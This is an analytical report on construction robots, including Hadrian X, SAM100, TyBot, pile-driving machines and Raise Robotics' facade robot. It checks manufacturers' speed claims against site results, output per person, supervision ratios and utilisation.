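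The cost fell by 31%, from 16 to 11 Singapore dollars per square metre, excluding the price of the robot, which Hu and colleagues did not know for Singapore. At 300 square metres a day for 250 days a year, the saving would be 375,000 Singapore dollars a year, which would have to cover the robot. Hu and colleagues call many of their figures rough estimates, and one of the paper's authors co-founded the company that makes the robot.

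The closest successor to the 2022 study, published in *Construction Robotics* in September 2025, applies the same evaluation method to a single robot, Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter. Dusty summarises it in *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026). The robot printed the layout for drywall, mechanical, electrical and plumbing work on an eight-storey medical building in Los Angeles. Labour fell from 2,500 hours to 824, a factor of 3.0, while the time from start to finish fell from 96.8 working days to 79.4, a factor of 1.2. The cost fell by about $131,000, from $206,000. Here too the manual figures come from a model built on contractors' estimates, and Dusty and the general contractor both supplied data.

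The 824 hours include 204 hours of extra coordination, which cost about $16,550. All four trades had to agree on one digital plan before the robot could print it, which took about five working days per floor. That work moved from craft workers on the site to engineers in the office, who cost about $81 an hour. The combined plan also produced some of the gain. With drywall alone, the labour saving would have been 56% instead of 68%, because the robot would not have replaced four separate crews walking the same floor.

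## Test conditions and working sites

Many of the robot speeds in these comparisons came from the manufacturers, who usually run their own tests and choose the job, the place and the people. Even an honest test can therefore produce a speed that no building site will match.

A block-laying robot repeats one movement on a long straight wall, but corners, doors and windows require cut blocks and awkward placements. If someone has already poured a level slab and stacked the blocks next to the machine, the robot doesn't have to wait for either. In tests, the maker's engineers usually run the robot, and they can clear faults that would leave a hired crew waiting for a technician.

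The company also chooses what to report. It can quote the best hour instead of the average, and the more hours it records, the better its best hour is likely to be. It can choose which manual crew to compare against too, and a crew half as fast raises the speedup as much as doubling the robot's speed.

### Hadrian X

Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, is a truck with a 32-metre boom. Workers load pallets of concrete blocks into the back. The machine separates the blocks, cuts some to size and sends them along the boom to an arm, which lays them in adhesive instead of mortar. New Atlas' *Bricklaying robots can now build tennis-court-sized walls in 4 hours* (2023) gives its rated top speed as 500 blocks an hour, but the averages FBR has reported are all lower.

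| Build | Model | Blocks laid | Blocks per hour | Wall per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial building, Byford, 2020 | Earlier | 4,075 | 174 to 180 | 15 to 16 m² |
| House, Wellard, 2021 | Earlier | 4,343 | 150 | 12 m² |
| Outdoor test, 2023 | New | Not given | 240 | Not given |
| Factory test, February 2024 | New | 751 | 330 | 24 m² |
| House in Florida, November 2024 | New | 1,912 | 190 to 240 | 15 to 18 m² |

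The Florida row is based on a full shift, assumed to be eight to ten hours, while the figures for the two Australian buildings include only the hours when the robot was laying.

Both the models and the blocks differ. The FBR house at Wellard, in Western Australia, used blocks measuring 390 by 230 millimetres and 90 millimetres thick. The American blocks in the factory test are about twice as thick but shorter, so each one covers less wall. The factory test was 1.9 times as fast as the build at Byford in blocks per hour, but only 1.5 times as fast in wall area per hour.

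Three FBR employees ran the machine in the factory test, at the company's own premises in Perth. They built a test structure with 21 metres of wall, which took about two and a quarter hours at 330 blocks an hour. A run that short leaves little time for anything to go wrong. At Byford the robot laid blocks for about 23 hours and faced hail, high winds and heavy rain, as Salvia reported in Masonry Magazine. People put in the ties that hold the two layers of wall together.

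Even the Byford average of 174 blocks an hour covers only the time when the machine was running. According to The Market Online, the work ran from one Tuesday to the next with the weekend off, which makes six working days. If those were eight-hour days, the building went up at about 85 blocks an hour, about half the reported average. The robot may not have caused all of the lost time, since masons were working on the same building.

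In its best hour at Byford, the robot laid 228 blocks, 31% above the average. In the 2023 outdoor test, the peak was 326 blocks per hour, 36% above the average of 240 (Sutton, 2023, *Hadrian X robotic brick-layer heading to U.S*). Later accounts tend to repeat the higher number. New Atlas reports a sustained rate of over 300 for what appears to be the same test. FBR's *The journey so far* gives the robot's commercial speed in 2020 as "over 200 blocks per hour", which fits the best hour at Byford but not the average. Electronics360's *Bricklaying robot stacks 360 blocks an hour to speed up homebuilding* (2025) gives "more than 285" in the text, and FBR's own accounts support only that lower figure.

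The Hadrian X robot is often compared with a bricklayer laying ordinary bricks. The Market Online converts the robot's 174 blocks an hour into 800 standard bricks and compares that with the world record of 914 bricks in an hour. Press reports say an average bricklayer lays 500 bricks a day, which makes 800 an hour nearly 13 times as fast. But much of that ratio comes from the size of the blocks, and a mason could lay large blocks too. The comparison is fairer for the heaviest blocks the robot can handle, at 45 kilograms, because one person could not lay those all day.

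### Nine houses in Florida

In January 2024 FBR agreed to build up to ten houses in Florida with CRH Ventures, the venture-capital arm of the building-materials group CRH. According to FBR (2024), the robot first had to average at least 285 blocks an hour with a crew of no more than three, once in the factory and once outdoors in Florida. CRH Ventures also bought an option to form a joint venture, which would order 20 robots at US$2 million each.

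The robot passed both the factory test and the outdoor test. FBR's *First Hadrian X® project outside Australia* shows that both test structures had 21 metres of wall. When the programme ended in December, FBR (2024) reported that the robot had then built the external walls of nine houses and that independent engineers had confirmed that all of them met building standards.

The eighth house was the fastest. According to FBR's *U.S. Demonstration Program Update* (2024), its walls, including the lintels over the openings, went up in a single shift with three operators. FBR lists 1,912 blocks for that house, which would be 239 blocks an hour over an eight-hour shift or 191 over a ten-hour shift. Those rates are 58% to 72% of the speed in the factory test, a good result for a house with doors and windows.

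It was also the best result from nine houses. FBR says the last few houses went faster but gives no times for them. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* for the year to June 2025 dates the announcement of the first house to 10 September and of the ninth to 2 December. The eight houses after the first therefore averaged about ten days each. FBR does not report what happened on those days, and the robot may have spent many of them waiting for the next site.

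Writers soon described the single-shift house build as a general ability of the robot. According to the award text in The Robot Report's *Hadrian X bricklaying robot builds first homes in demo program*, the machine can build the wall of a house in a day. *24 heures pour construire une maison* (Filankembo, September 2026) still gave 24 hours as the time to build a house, although in Florida the robot had built only the outside walls.

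CRH Ventures let its option lapse on 16 February 2025. FBR's *Joint Venture Option Period Concludes* (2025) gives no reason. The robot had met the speed requirement twice, so the lapse is not evidence that it was too slow. CRH Ventures may have had doubts about the price, the market or its own plans.

Under the agreement, the venture would have bought each batch of robots after the first three only if the existing robots reached a gross margin of 30% and a utilisation of 75%, averaged over at least six months. The conditions don't include a lay rate, probably because owning a robot costs the same however many blocks it lays. Repaying US$2 million over 12 years and paying FBR US$220,000 a year for maintenance comes to about US$387,000 a year before interest. A robot that lays 200 blocks an hour and works most days is therefore a better purchase than one that lays 330 and works one day in ten.

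FBR's finances deteriorated after that. It first reported a loss of A$29.0 million for the year to June 2025, but later accounts put the loss at A$83.0 million, mainly because FBR wrote down its assets by A$52.2 million. About A$39.5 million of the write-down was past spending on developing Hadrian. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) shows a loss of A$7.7 million for the following year and A$27,814 in cash at year end. The company expects its auditor to note a material uncertainty about whether it can stay in business.

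FBR's revenue for the year to June 2026 was A$551,558, none of it from building walls. Its *Appendix 4D Half year report* shows that A$528,661 came from selling trucks and the rest from Samsung Heavy Industries, for which FBR is developing a shipbuilding robot.

The company has cut its spending and now describes itself as a technology business with several products. It has launched a welding robot called Mantis and announced another, Firehawk, to line steelmaking ladles with heat-resistant bricks. It still plans to build walls for customers in Western Australia and Victoria, and has a non-binding agreement to sell one Hadrian for A$7.8 million. It also proposed a business, Hadrian Homes, that would finish a whole house in under 100 days, but the Western Australian government's housing fund turned down its application. A completion time is more useful to a home buyer than a lay rate because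 it includes the work of all the other trades.

### Built Robotics' pile driver

Solar farms stand on steel posts called piles, and a large farm needs tens of thousands of them. In 2023 the American company Built Robotics launched the RPD 35, an excavator that carries almost 200 piles and drives them with a hammer on its arm. Months before the first deliveries, pv magazine reported an estimate that the machine and a crew of two could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team.

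The company also claimed that the machine was up to five times faster, although 300 piles is only three times 100. Robotics and Automation News (2023) repeats the fivefold figure without giving a baseline. The figure may refer to output per person. Two people installing 300 piles place 150 each. If a conventional team installing 100 had three or four people, each would place 25 to 33, and the ratio per person would be between 4.5 and 6.

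In early 2025 the contractor Bouygues Construction Australia tried a later Built Robotics system at Goorambat East, the solar farm where LUMI installed panels. ARENA had contributed A$1.3 million. In Renew Economy's *Robots are coming! Machines being tested at solar projects for pile driving*, Bastien Sauvet, the contractor's project director, said the robots installed 120 piles a day, while crews using the traditional method averaged over 250.

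The two robot rates and the two manual rates give four possible speedups.

| Robot's piles per day | Ratio to 100 by hand | Ratio to 250 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (estimate for the 2023 machine) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 120 (Goorambat East, 2025) | 1.2 | 0.48 |

The robot is three times as fast as people in the launch estimate but about half as fast in the trial, a difference of more than six times. The robot's lower output accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the faster manual crews account for another 2.5. At their Goorambat speed, the robots would have been 20% faster than the conventional team in Built Robotics' comparison. If the 2023 machine had reached its full estimated speed at Goorambat, it would have been only 20% faster than Sauvet's crews.

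The trial used different machines from those in the 2023 claim, so it did not test that claim. The RPD 35 carries its own piles and hammers them in. At Goorambat, one autonomous machine positioned each pile and a second vibrated it into the ground. Renew Economy calls this system a prototype. But the manual rate does not depend on which robot is on site, so the difference in baselines is still a problem for the 2023 claim.

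Either baseline could be right for its own site, since hard ground slows everyone down and a "team" may mean one pile-driving rig or several. Neither Sauvet nor Built Robotics says how many people or machines were in the conventional team. Built Robotics had a commercial reason to choose a slow baseline. Sauvet was promoting the trial, so he had little reason to exaggerate the manual rate. He said in pv magazine's *AI-driven piling system supports 250 MW solar project in Australia* (April 2025) that the system was "accelerating timelines". ESD News' *Robotic piling on trial at ENGIE's Goorambat East Solar Farm* also reported that it speeds up the work. Anyone who read only those two articles would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

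The figure of 120 piles a day is itself a rate for good days. The robots started in February and finished 1,700 piles in mid-April, which is 14 days' work at that pace. Over all the working days in that period, they averaged between 30 and 55 piles a day, depending on when in February they started. As with LUMI, this is a harsh way to judge a trial. However, the operators were Built Robotics' own employees or people the company had trained, so inexperienced operators did not slow the work.

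The daily rate could also rise with longer working days. Vibration is quieter than hammering, and Leigh Newbery of Engie, the farm's owner, expects that crews will be able to work longer. Country News' *Robot takes on a pile of work* reports that the system can run 24 hours a day. If the 120 piles took eight hours, the same pace around the clock would yield 360, more than a manual crew installs in its normal shift. People still had to load the piles, though, so some workers would have to work nights.

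### How much prototypes improve

A robot maker can fairly object that these results are for early machines. Country News reports that the goal for the Goorambat system is 300 piles a day, and that the developers want it to load itself. At 300 piles a day, it would be 2.5 times as fast as in the trial and slightly faster than Sauvet's crews.

Hadrian X has improved about that much in some respects and less in others. The earlier model averaged 150 blocks an hour at Wellard in 2021, counting only laying time. Three years later, the new model laid 190 to 240 an hour over a whole shift in Florida, roughly 30% to 60% more on real houses. This understates the progress because the Florida rate includes stoppages. However, the Florida house was the robot's fastest, while the Wellard house was an ordinary one, which exaggerates the gain.

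FBR's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2020 it told Salvia that an upgrade already under way would take the robot past 300 blocks and 25 square metres of wall an hour. More than three years later, the new model reached 330 blocks an hour in the factory, but only 24 square metres. In 2023 the company expected that the robot would eventually build the walls of a standard single-storey house in a day, and it did so within about a year. Equipment World's *Mobile bricklaying robot Hadrian X coming to US* reported that the latest generation would lay more than 500 blocks an hour, but FBR has not reported a test that came close to that rate.

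Larger blocks have recently helped Hadrian build faster. In October 2025 a newer version built a test structure in 81 minutes, including nine minutes of delays, at about 36 square metres of wall an hour. That is 1.5 times the 2024 factory result, but by June 2026 FBR had earned nothing from building walls with the machine, so FBR had not shown the new speed on a paying customer's site.

A forecaster who assumed Hadrian X would never improve on its 2020 or 2021 site results would have underestimated it, but expecting it to reach its design speed soon would have overestimated it by more. The factory results better predicted how the machine would perform on a good day about nine months later.

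Buyers and governments are still investing in construction robots in the expectation that they will improve. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, reports that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success for years, but that this is starting to change as the technology advances. ARENA's October 2026 funding for solar-robot factories is one example of this investment. The agency helped pay for both robot trials at Goorambat East, so it has presumably seen more of the results than the public has. Its decision is some evidence that the machines are worth building in large numbers, but weaker evidence of their present speed, because ARENA can fund a robot that is slower than a crew today if it expects the next one to be faster.

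## The people who work alongside the robot

A robot that reaches its advertised speed on a working site may still save little labour, because people have to load it, run it and finish what it leaves undone.

The bricklaying robot SAM100 needs three people, according to ForConstructionPros. A mason operates it, and a tender loads it with bricks and mortar. A second mason fastens the ties that hold the brick face to the wall behind, removes excess mortar and lays the bricks at corners and other awkward places.

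The Plainsman's *Robot helps build Performing Arts Center one brick at a time* (2018) describes the operator's work on a site in Auburn, Alabama. The operator lined up a laser to keep the rows straight, followed the robot's path on a tablet and blocked out any bricks that would have covered the scaffolding ties. The tablet gave a warning when bricks jammed on the conveyor or the mortar was too soft or too hard. The masonry contractor had never used the robot, so its maker, Construction Robotics, kept a man on site for two weeks. Staff in New York could also look at problems through the tablet's camera.

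Scott Peters, a co-founder of Construction Robotics, says in ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that the robot works well on long straight walls but not on buildings with many changes of direction. *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019) describes a Navy dormitory site in Illinois where 20 masons worked alongside a SAM. They laid fewer bricks than masons used to and spent more of their time checking quality and cleaning joints.

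### Output per person

Labour productivity counts everyone the task needs, even a technician on a video link. (In office work, someone who checks an AI system's draft belongs in the count for the same reason.) The gain from a robot is therefore the product of two ratios:

gain per person = (pace with the robot ÷ pace by hand) × (people by hand ÷ people with the robot)

A robot that works six times as fast as one mason but needs three people only doubles output per person. The sixfold figure may accurately describe the machine's speed, but it overstates the gain in output per person by a factor of three.

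Four sets of figures for SAM100 allow this calculation. In *Robotic bricklayers gear up for construction demand* (Demaitre, 2015), the maker says the robot lays 200 bricks an hour with two trained workers, while a mason lays 400 to 600 light bricks a day. ForConstructionPros reports that the later model lays 3,000 a day, "two to three times the rate of a pair of masons", which implies 500 to 750 bricks a day for each mason.

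The other two come from building projects. *Meet SAM*, by Shockey, the general contractor for a sports building at Shenandoah University in Virginia, reports a record of 3,270 bricks in eight hours and lists four jobs around the robot: feeding bricks, refilling mortar, finishing joints and cleaning. The University of Nevada, Reno's *University Arts Building construction first in Nevada to use bricklaying robot* gives a top pace of 200 to 250 bricks an hour with a crew of five, compared with 250 a day for a mason.

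The table assumes an eight-hour day where a source gives only an hourly pace. For Shenandoah, it uses the press figure of 500 bricks a day for a mason.

| Figures | Bricks per day with robot | People with robot | Robot compared with one mason | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, 2015 | 1,600 | 2 | 2.7 to 4.0 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Later model | 3,000 | 3 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Shenandoah, record day | 3,270 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
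| Reno | 1,600 to 2,000 | 5 | 6.4 to 8.0 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The sources differ on the crew, the robot's pace and the mason's pace, but the gain per person is between 1.3 and 2.0 in every row.

Most rows overstate the robot's gains by assuming it runs for eight hours without stopping, which no machine does. But the comparison also understates them, because the manual figures count masons without the labourers who bring them bricks and mortar. A savings table that Construction Robotics publishes for MULE, its lifting arm for heavy blocks, counts one labourer per mason. If bricklayers need that many too, the gains per person double, to between 2.6 and 4.0. Bricks are lighter than blocks, so the true gains are probably between the original and doubled figures.

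Peters once claimed a smaller speedup than sixfold. In the Mason Contractors Association of America's *D.C.'s first brick-laying robot in action* (2015), he said that a mason working with SAM can lay two to four times as many bricks as a mason alone, and that labourers also support the robot. The association's *Lay it again, SAM*, from the same year, gave the robot's pace as 230 bricks an hour, against 300 to 500 a day for a mason. Even so, the makers expected cost savings of only 30%.

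The gain also depends on how many people work alongside the robot. *Brick by brick, robot lays foundation for a new future in masonry* (Jones, 2015) describes a demonstration in Maryland where SAM100 laid more than 4,000 large bricks in 22 hours and 48 minutes. Three crews from three companies worked staggered shifts to keep it going. The maker told Demaitre that a mason lays 300 to 350 bricks of that size a day, so the same work would take one mason 11 to 13 days. If each crew had two people working one shift each, the robot roughly doubled output per person, but if each had four, it added almost nothing.

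### Two university buildings

The figures for the Reno arts building cover a whole job, not just a day. Jeff Van Dellen, project manager at the general contractor, said the robot sped up the brick veneer work by 50%. The university says the work took two to three months instead of four to five, a speedup of about 1.8x using the midpoints of both ranges.

The saving in labour was probably smaller. At 250 bricks a day, one mason would need 400 days to lay the building's roughly 100,000 bricks. Five people working 21 days a month for two to three months put in 210 to 315 person-days. If those five laid every brick, output per person rose 1.3 to 1.9 times. But the university credits the robot with only a little over 60,000 bricks, and the masonry foreman, Robert DeBenedetto, said that other crews could work elsewhere on the building while five people worked with SAM. If other masons laid the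 remaining 40,000 by hand, that adds 160 person-days, for a total of 370 to 475. In that case the veneer went up faster mainly because more people were working on it, and output per person hardly changed. The estimates for manual work leave out labourers, and counting them would make the robot's result somewhat better.

That may still have been a good outcome for the contractor, because DeBenedetto said he could not hire enough masons to do the work that SAM did.

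The figures for Shenandoah are higher but inconsistent. Shockey reports that the robot placed nearly 375,000 bricks in three months, and that one worker would have needed more than 20 months. That makes the robot almost seven times as fast as one worker, or 1.7 times as fast per person with a team of four. But even at its record pace of 3,270 bricks a day, the robot would have laid about 206,000 bricks in three months (63 working days). Either it worked long extra shifts, which would add to the labour, or the total includes bricks that masons laid by hand.

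### Slower machines that save labour

LUMI, with a crew of two, saved labour while working more slowly than a manual crew. So did two machines from the Stanford comparison of ten robots. One of them, Kewazo's Liftbot, carries scaffold parts up a rail fixed to the face of a building, while workers load it at one end and unload it at the other. It took 78% longer than a human chain to move the same material, but needed four people instead of ten. Labour per load was 71% of the manual figure (1.78 × 0.4), so each person was 1.4 times as productive.

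The gain seems to have been larger over the whole scaffold. The hoist saved about 360 hours of labour at $55 an hour, or $19,800, and cost $10,000 a month to rent. The net saving of $9,800 matches the reported 33% cut in cost only if the manual job took about 540 hours. The hoist crew would then have needed about 180 hours, a threefold gain per person. That fits the study's result for the whole project, where the hoist crew finished 1.3 times faster with 40% of the workers, but not the hoist's slower time per load. The study does not explain this discrepancy, though the whole-project result may draw on the newer tests in which the hoist crew beat the human chain.

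Obayashi, a large Japanese contractor, designed its driverless carts to move materials as fast as labourers do. On site they took 50% longer to carry the same amount, because finding the materials took more time. The company then reorganised the work so that two carts ran day and night with an operator, and two crew members joined them during the day.

The mixed team moved about 210 tons a day, 68% more than the 125 tons of a five-person day crew, for almost the same daily cost. But it worked two shifts and averaged 105 tons in each, 16% less than the manual crew. The project's 1.7x speedup therefore came from working at night rather than from faster carts. If one operator worked each shift, the team used four person-shifts a day and moved about 52 tons in each, roughly double the 25 tons each person moved by hand.

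Two things weaken this result. The study reports that the mixed team matched the productivity of the five workers, and if that means the same 125 tons a day, output per person rose by a factor of only 1.25. The carts also needed a special lift costing $12,000 per project. At the reported saving of about $4.28 a ton, the lift pays for itself after about 2,800 tons, or roughly two weeks of work, and a small building might not need that much material.

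### One operator for several robots

Most of the ten robots needed an operator nearby, usually one for each machine. Obayashi's two carts shared an operator, and only the roof-inspection drone could work without human intervention. Engineers call the number of robots per operator the supervision ratio. Raising this ratio increases output per person even if no robot gets faster.

How much output per person rises depends on what the rest of the crew does. Four SAM100s, each with its own operator, tender and finishing mason, need 12 people. If one operator could run all four, they would need nine, and output per person would rise by a third, from 1,000 bricks a day to 1,333. Even with no operators, it would rise by only half, to 1,500, because the eight tenders and finishing masons would still be there.

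The gain is much larger when the operator is the machine's whole crew. SafeAI's self-driving loader, for example, took 20 days to do work that took a human driver 14. With one operator watching it full time, output per person was 0.7 times the manual figure. If that operator watched four such loaders, each job would take five operator-days instead of 20, and output per person would be 2.8 times the manual figure. Each job would still finish six days later than with a driver.

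How many robots one person can look after depends on how often the robots need help. The operator of the Canvas drywall robot had to attend to it for 30% of its running time, so one person could look after at most three. Even with three, if the robots needed help at random moments, two or more would need it at once about 22% of the time, and at least one would have to wait.

By 2026, at least one construction firm had passed four machines per operator. Kajima, another large Japanese contractor, has used driverless machines at full scale on the Naruse Dam in northern Japan since 2020. Its engineers 出石 and 浜本 (2024) report in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* that since fiscal 2023 three operators have run 14 bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks from a control room in another part of the country. That is 4.7 machines each if all three work at once, and more if they take turns. Work continued day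 and night, and in May 2023 the site set a Japanese monthly record by placing 281,000 cubic metres of material.

Dam building suits this kind of control because the machines repeat the same cycle of carrying, spreading and rolling. Software plans the work in advance, scheduling up to about 1,500 tasks for 30 machines over 12 hours. Shaping the slopes at the edges is less regular, so a person still does it with a remotely operated excavator.

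Kajima's next example shows how a high supervision ratio can overstate the labour saved. On an earthworks site in Sendai, one person controlled six machines, but only a bulldozer and a roller were automated. The other four were trucks with drivers, so five people ran six machines. If each machine would otherwise have had its own driver, and the automated machines kept pace with manned ones, output per person rose by at most 20%.

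Other firms have reported fewer machines per operator, or less exact figures. In 2019 the American contractor Mortenson told Alsever that its workers often monitored several self-driving bulldozers at once on wind farms and then checked the work. *Japan’s Obayashi Successfully Operates Multiple Construction Machines Remotely from 550km Away* (Daily Engineering & Construction News, 2022) describes an experiment with one operator and three linked machines. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that by September 2026 one operator was supervising three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico.

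A machine that runs without an operator on board does not necessarily save labour. Obando (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, reports that excavators now dig this way for the contractors Sundt and Zachry. If one person watched each excavator from a trailer, the work would take as many operator-hours as before, although the operator would be safer.

All of these machines move or compact earth. No contractor appears to have reported a ratio of four for robots that drill, lay bricks or finish walls, which work in tighter spaces and closer to people. The Singapore government agency JTC reports in *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation* that a robot that drills overhead holes still needs an operator to control it. JTC also describes a robot that took over much of the heavy lifting on another job, where a joint study with two public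 authorities found a 30% gain in labour productivity.

People's attention may limit how many robots one person can supervise, even when the robots rarely need help. Machinery Market describes an experiment with self-driving road vehicles in which people supervised best with about five vehicles. They did as well with up to seven but much worse with nine, and some intervened too often with only three. The limit could be higher for construction machines, which are slower and work on closed sites. For a robot like SAM100, the limit would hardly matter, because going from four robots per operator to eight would reduce the crew per robot only from 2.25 people to 2.13.

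## Setup, moves and waiting

A robot that needs only a small crew still saves little if it stands idle for most of its time on site. LUMI probably placed panels for about 63% of each shift, and the Jaibot in the Arizona calculation would have been idle for more than half of its rental. Some time is lost before work starts, while people deliver, assemble and calibrate the machine. More is lost later, when they move it between floors, clear its path or repair it. Sometimes the robot also has to wait for the trade ahead of it to finish.

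### From nameplate rate to effective rate

A contractor can estimate what a machine will really produce by multiplying its advertised speed by three fractions:

effective rate = nameplate rate × utilisation × speed fraction × good share

Utilisation is the share of time a machine spends working, which was 63% for LUMI. The speed fraction is the machine's running speed divided by its nameplate rate, and the good share is the fraction of its output that nobody has to redo. Factory engineers call the product of these three fractions overall equipment effectiveness. A machine with 80% on each delivers good output at only 51% of its nameplate rate.

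TyBot, a robot from the Pittsburgh company Advanced Construction Robotics (ACR), ties reinforcing bars, the steel rods inside concrete, where they cross on a bridge deck. It hangs from a gantry that rolls along the deck, and it uses cameras to find each crossing before wrapping wire around it. In the Stanford comparison of ten robots, its rate was 1,000 ties an hour. Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* gives a worker's rate as 150 to 250 ties an hour, so the headline speedup is about fivefold.

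The Stanford students studied TyBot for a six-span highway bridge in Louisiana. The contractor allowed a week for each span, and the robot would have been active on only one or two days per span. Two days out of five is a utilisation of 0.4. ENR's *Robot Ties More Than 11K Rebar Intersections on Florida Project* gives ACR's figure of roughly 36,000 ties in a 40-hour week, which is 900 an hour, or a speed fraction of 0.9. The students expected up to 3% of the ties to need correcting, so the good share is 0.97.

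1,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 350 ties an hour

That is 1.8 times the rate of a worker who makes 200 ties an hour and redoes 5% of them, the figures the students used for manual work. But the comparison is biased against the robot, because it averages the robot's output over the whole week and the worker's only over the hours spent tying. Although ironworkers also can't tie bars until they are laid, they can spend the rest of the week laying them, which the robot can't do.

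### Waiting for the bars

Once it has bars to tie, TyBot comes close to its advertised speed. Global Construction Review's *Rebar-tying robot sets 2022 record with 11,000 ties in one day* (2022) reports that it made 11,044 ties in one Florida shift, at more than 1,100 an hour. On a Wisconsin bridge it made 17,823 in two shifts, according to Construction Dive, which is about 1,100 an hour if the shifts lasted eight hours and 900 if they lasted ten. So nearly all of the gap between its advertised and effective speeds comes from time when it isn't tying.

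The robot can't start until a crew has carried the bars to the deck and laid them out. ForConstructionPros' *Florida Bridge Contractor Automates Rebar Tying* (2022) describes several workers carrying each length of steel together. ACR recommends that this crew stay at least one shift ahead of the robot. If the crew needs a five-day week to lay the bars for a span and TyBot ties them in two days, the robot is idle for the other three. TyBot 3.0 makes about 1,200 ties an hour, so it would be idle for longer.

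The number of days TyBot ties each week also determines whether it saves money. On those days, the robot and two workers do the work of six. At the study's wage of $100 an hour and rental of $3,600 a week, the wages saved on four workers cover the rental after nine hours of tying. Using the robot for one eight-hour day a week would cost about 8% more than tying by hand. Using it for two days would cost 29% less, which is the saving the study reported, and five days would cost 52% less.

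Assembly matters mainly on small decks. Global Construction Review's *Rebar-tying robot set loose on big Florida highway project* reports that assembling the robot takes two workers and a crane operator up to four hours, or 12 person-hours. At the Wisconsin deck's density of about 25 ties per square metre, a worker could tie 100 square metres by hand in about 12 hours, so on a deck of that size assembly would take as much labour as tying. On 900 square metres, the minimum in the Stanford comparison, it would take about a tenth as much labour as tying. That minimum isn't strict, since the Wisconsin deck was only about 720 square metres. ACR now puts setup at about two hours.

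The deck also has to be regular. TyBot needs a flat grid of bars and a rail along each side to roll on. The students expected it to remove 72% of the work done bent over on the Louisiana bridge, but 33% in a Swiss data centre with columns and a more complicated layout of bars.

Robots also lose time between projects. By 2022 TyBots had made just under three million ties on more than 33 projects, an average of at most about 90,000 per project. At 1,000 ties an hour, that is about 90 hours of work. One robot would need about 22 such projects in a row, with no time lost in transport, to fill a working year of 2,000 hours.

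ACR developed a second robot, IronBOT, to reduce the waiting. It carries and places bundles of bars weighing up to 5,000 pounds. The Florida contractor planned to start using it later in 2022. If IronBOT laid bars as fast as TyBot ties them, TyBot's utilisation could more than double without any change to TyBot.

### One robot on ten building sites

TyBot works outdoors on one level, but a robot inside a tall building has to get to each floor before it can work there. *A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment* (2026) describes how this went on ten US projects in eight states. The robot, made and supplied by Raise Robotics, marks and fastens the brackets that hold glass panels to the edge of each floor. The paper comes from inside the company and covers 4,528 robot-hours up to April 2026, an average of about 450 per project.

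On the first project, in March 2024, the robot didn't fit in the construction hoist, the temporary lift on the outside of the building, because its arm stood too high in its normal resting position. The crew had to fold the arm by hand on the loading dock. The robot changes floors dozens of times on a tall building, and the alternative to the hoist is a tower crane that other trades also need. Raise lowered the arm's resting position in the next version.

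Moves along a floor are shorter but far more frequent. The robot has to shift after about every three mullions (the vertical bars between panes), or hundreds to thousands of times per project. Each shift took 130 seconds on the original tracked base. A thousand shifts would take 36 hours, or 8% of the hours logged on an average project, and three thousand would take 108 hours. Raise estimates that a new base that can roll sideways should cut each shift to 42 seconds, but the new base works less well on rough floors. Raise first sent it out in May 2026 and had not yet published measured times.

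Some delays were unrelated to the machine's speed. The robot takes its positions from a building information model, a detailed digital plan. On the seventh project, a renovation near Los Angeles, the contractor's model had overlapping shapes and missing data, and the robot's software could not import it. The contractor had to issue a new one, which delayed the work by two days.

Cold weather stopped the robot on another site, in Austin. In ENR's *What 5,000 Autonomous Hours in Heavy Industry Taught Us*, Rishabh Aggarwal, who runs Raise, describes a morning at about −5 °C when the lubricant in the arm's joints stiffened. The arm's sensors registered the extra resistance as a collision, and it stopped repeatedly with part of it near the edge of the eighth floor. Engineers needed two to three hours to recover it, which is between a quarter and half of a shift, since Raise's robots work six to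 eight hours. The company then replaced the arm on every robot with one rated for a wider range of temperatures.

### Small tolerances and unrepresentative sites

Small margins can also combine to stop work. For the tenth project, the robot, which is about 2.1 metres tall, was due to travel in a box truck with about 2.4 metres of headroom. That left about 30 centimetres, and a forklift has to raise the robot 10 to 15 centimetres to unload it, which uses up to half of that margin. The crew noticed the problem beforehand and changed trucks, which added two hours.

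Tilt is a harder problem because its effect grows with the length of the arm. A base that leans by one degree moves the end of a 1.27-metre arm by about 22 millimetres, and the brackets have to be placed to within a few millimetres. To reduce the error, Raise added legs that lift the robot off its wheels, measurements from fixed points on the site, and a correction for the arm's own errors. The average error fell to 1.7 millimetres in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The legs take less than ten seconds to deploy, but the robot has to use them every time it moves.

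The first nine projects had all used flatbed trucks, which have no roof, so nobody had needed to check the headroom. The first three contractors were large firms with well-kept digital models, so importing models looked like a solved problem until the seventh project. *A Decision Framework* warns that the first three deployments do not represent the next thirty. Early sites may cover only the easy end of a range, as with the models, or miss a whole category, as with the trucks.

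If one site in ten has some awkward feature and sites are independent, there is a 73% chance that none of the first three has it and a 39% chance that none of the first nine does. The real chance of missing the feature is higher, because a robot company often returns to the same contractors and regions, which makes its sites less varied. A forecaster who has results from a handful of early sites should therefore expect some trouble that those results don't contain. Improvements to the robot between sites can reduce later trouble, as when Raise fixed the hoist problem after one project.

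The incidents in the paper add up to only a few lost days in more than 4,500 robot-hours, but they are examples, not a complete log. The paper also gives no output rates, so we can't calculate an effective rate from its data. *Raise Robotics*, a page by Universal Robots, which supplies the robot's arms, advertises a threefold gain over manual labour. Raise also reports that the ten projects spared workers about 13,500 hours at exposed floor edges, almost exactly three times the 4,528 robot-hours. Raise may have calculated the 13,500 by multiplying the robot-hours by three, in which case it doesn't support the advertised gain.

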